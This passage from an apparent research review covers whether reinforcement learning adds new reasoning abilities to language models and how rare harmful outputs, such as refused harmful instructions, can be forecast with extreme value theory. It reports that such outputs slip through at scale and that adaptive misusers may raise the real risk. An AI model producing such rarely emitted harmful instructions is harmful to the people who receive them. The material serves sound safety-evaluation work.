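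Qu's results with Gemma-3-1B show how much the difference can matter. The model had learned both string operations separately but never passed a test problem before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it passed 48% of the time, averaged over three runs. The training records showed that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, a success rate of about one in 21,000 if it solved each of the six only once. Two Qwen models with the same preparation never improved.

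The conflicting results may therefore come from different starting points. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, found that RL did not expand capability on pure reasoning but produced a net gain of four problems on tasks where each search depended on the previous one. That gain is small and was measured on a single base model.

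Training on a few solutions from a stronger model can also change the result. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a guided version. The guided version first trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the ability of the model being trained, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the guided version raised it by 9.8.

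### What this means for forecasts from base models

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a base model's pass@k at large $k$ is a rough ceiling on what training can achieve. A forecaster could then extrapolate solve probabilities from small base models to a larger one, and treat even a low probability as a sign of what the larger model might do after training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, though, the trained models fell well short of this ceiling, with pass@1 about 43 points below the base model's pass@256.

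If training can also add new solutions, a base model's repeated failure doesn't limit what it can do after training, so an evaluator must test models after training. Gemma's result is a reason to do so whether or not training adds new solutions, because training raised the model's success rate from a level that most tests would record as zero to close to one half.

Base-model measurements seem useful for comparing models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from throughout pretraining, and those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) proposes using pass@k at large $k$ to choose which fine-tuned checkpoint to train further.

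They are much weaker at predicting which problems will improve. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the best signal from the base model correlated with the gains on individual problems at 0.28 for one base model and 0.16 for another. The gains of a different, already trained version of the same base model predicted them better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28. This is a problem for forecasting a particular dangerous task rather than an average over many.

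### Rare behaviour across many users

Developers also worry about things a model can already do but almost never does, such as giving harmful instructions it normally refuses to give. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses will probably not appear in a test with 1,000 requests, but it will appear often if the model answers a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast such behaviour from small tests. For each request, they measured the probability that the model's response would show the behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, their formula makes

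$$-\log(-\log Q(n))$$

a straight line against $\log n$. This is Hu and colleagues' log-minus-log plot turned upside down, with the number of requests in place of the number of parameters. Jones and colleagues justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and they fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has a probability above 0.000001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.0001. The negative log of the probability falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor for each of the next two tenfold increases in requests, the forecast for the worst request in 100,000 is about 0.017, even though no request in the test had a probability close to that.

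Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For harmful instructions, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities were too low 72% of the time.

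Most of these results use the probability of one specific harmful response, which, like reference likelihood, leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per request and counted those containing key information. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5, on topics where each of 100 requests had a probability below 0.5. The researchers also assumed that the test requests come from the same distribution as those the model will receive later. But people who try to misuse a model change their requests when the first ones fail, so the true risk could be higher than the forecast.

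Jones and colleagues forecast how one finished model will behave as the number of requests grows, while PassUntil is used to predict how a model that does not yet exist will perform on a fixed set of problems. A good result in one setting is no evidence for the other, even though the plots look alike. To forecast how often a future model will misbehave across a billion requests, a developer would have to measure the highest per-request probabilities of misbehavior in several smaller models and find that they change regularly with model size. Safety training makes such regularity less likely, because developers adjust it from one model to the next to lower these probabilities.
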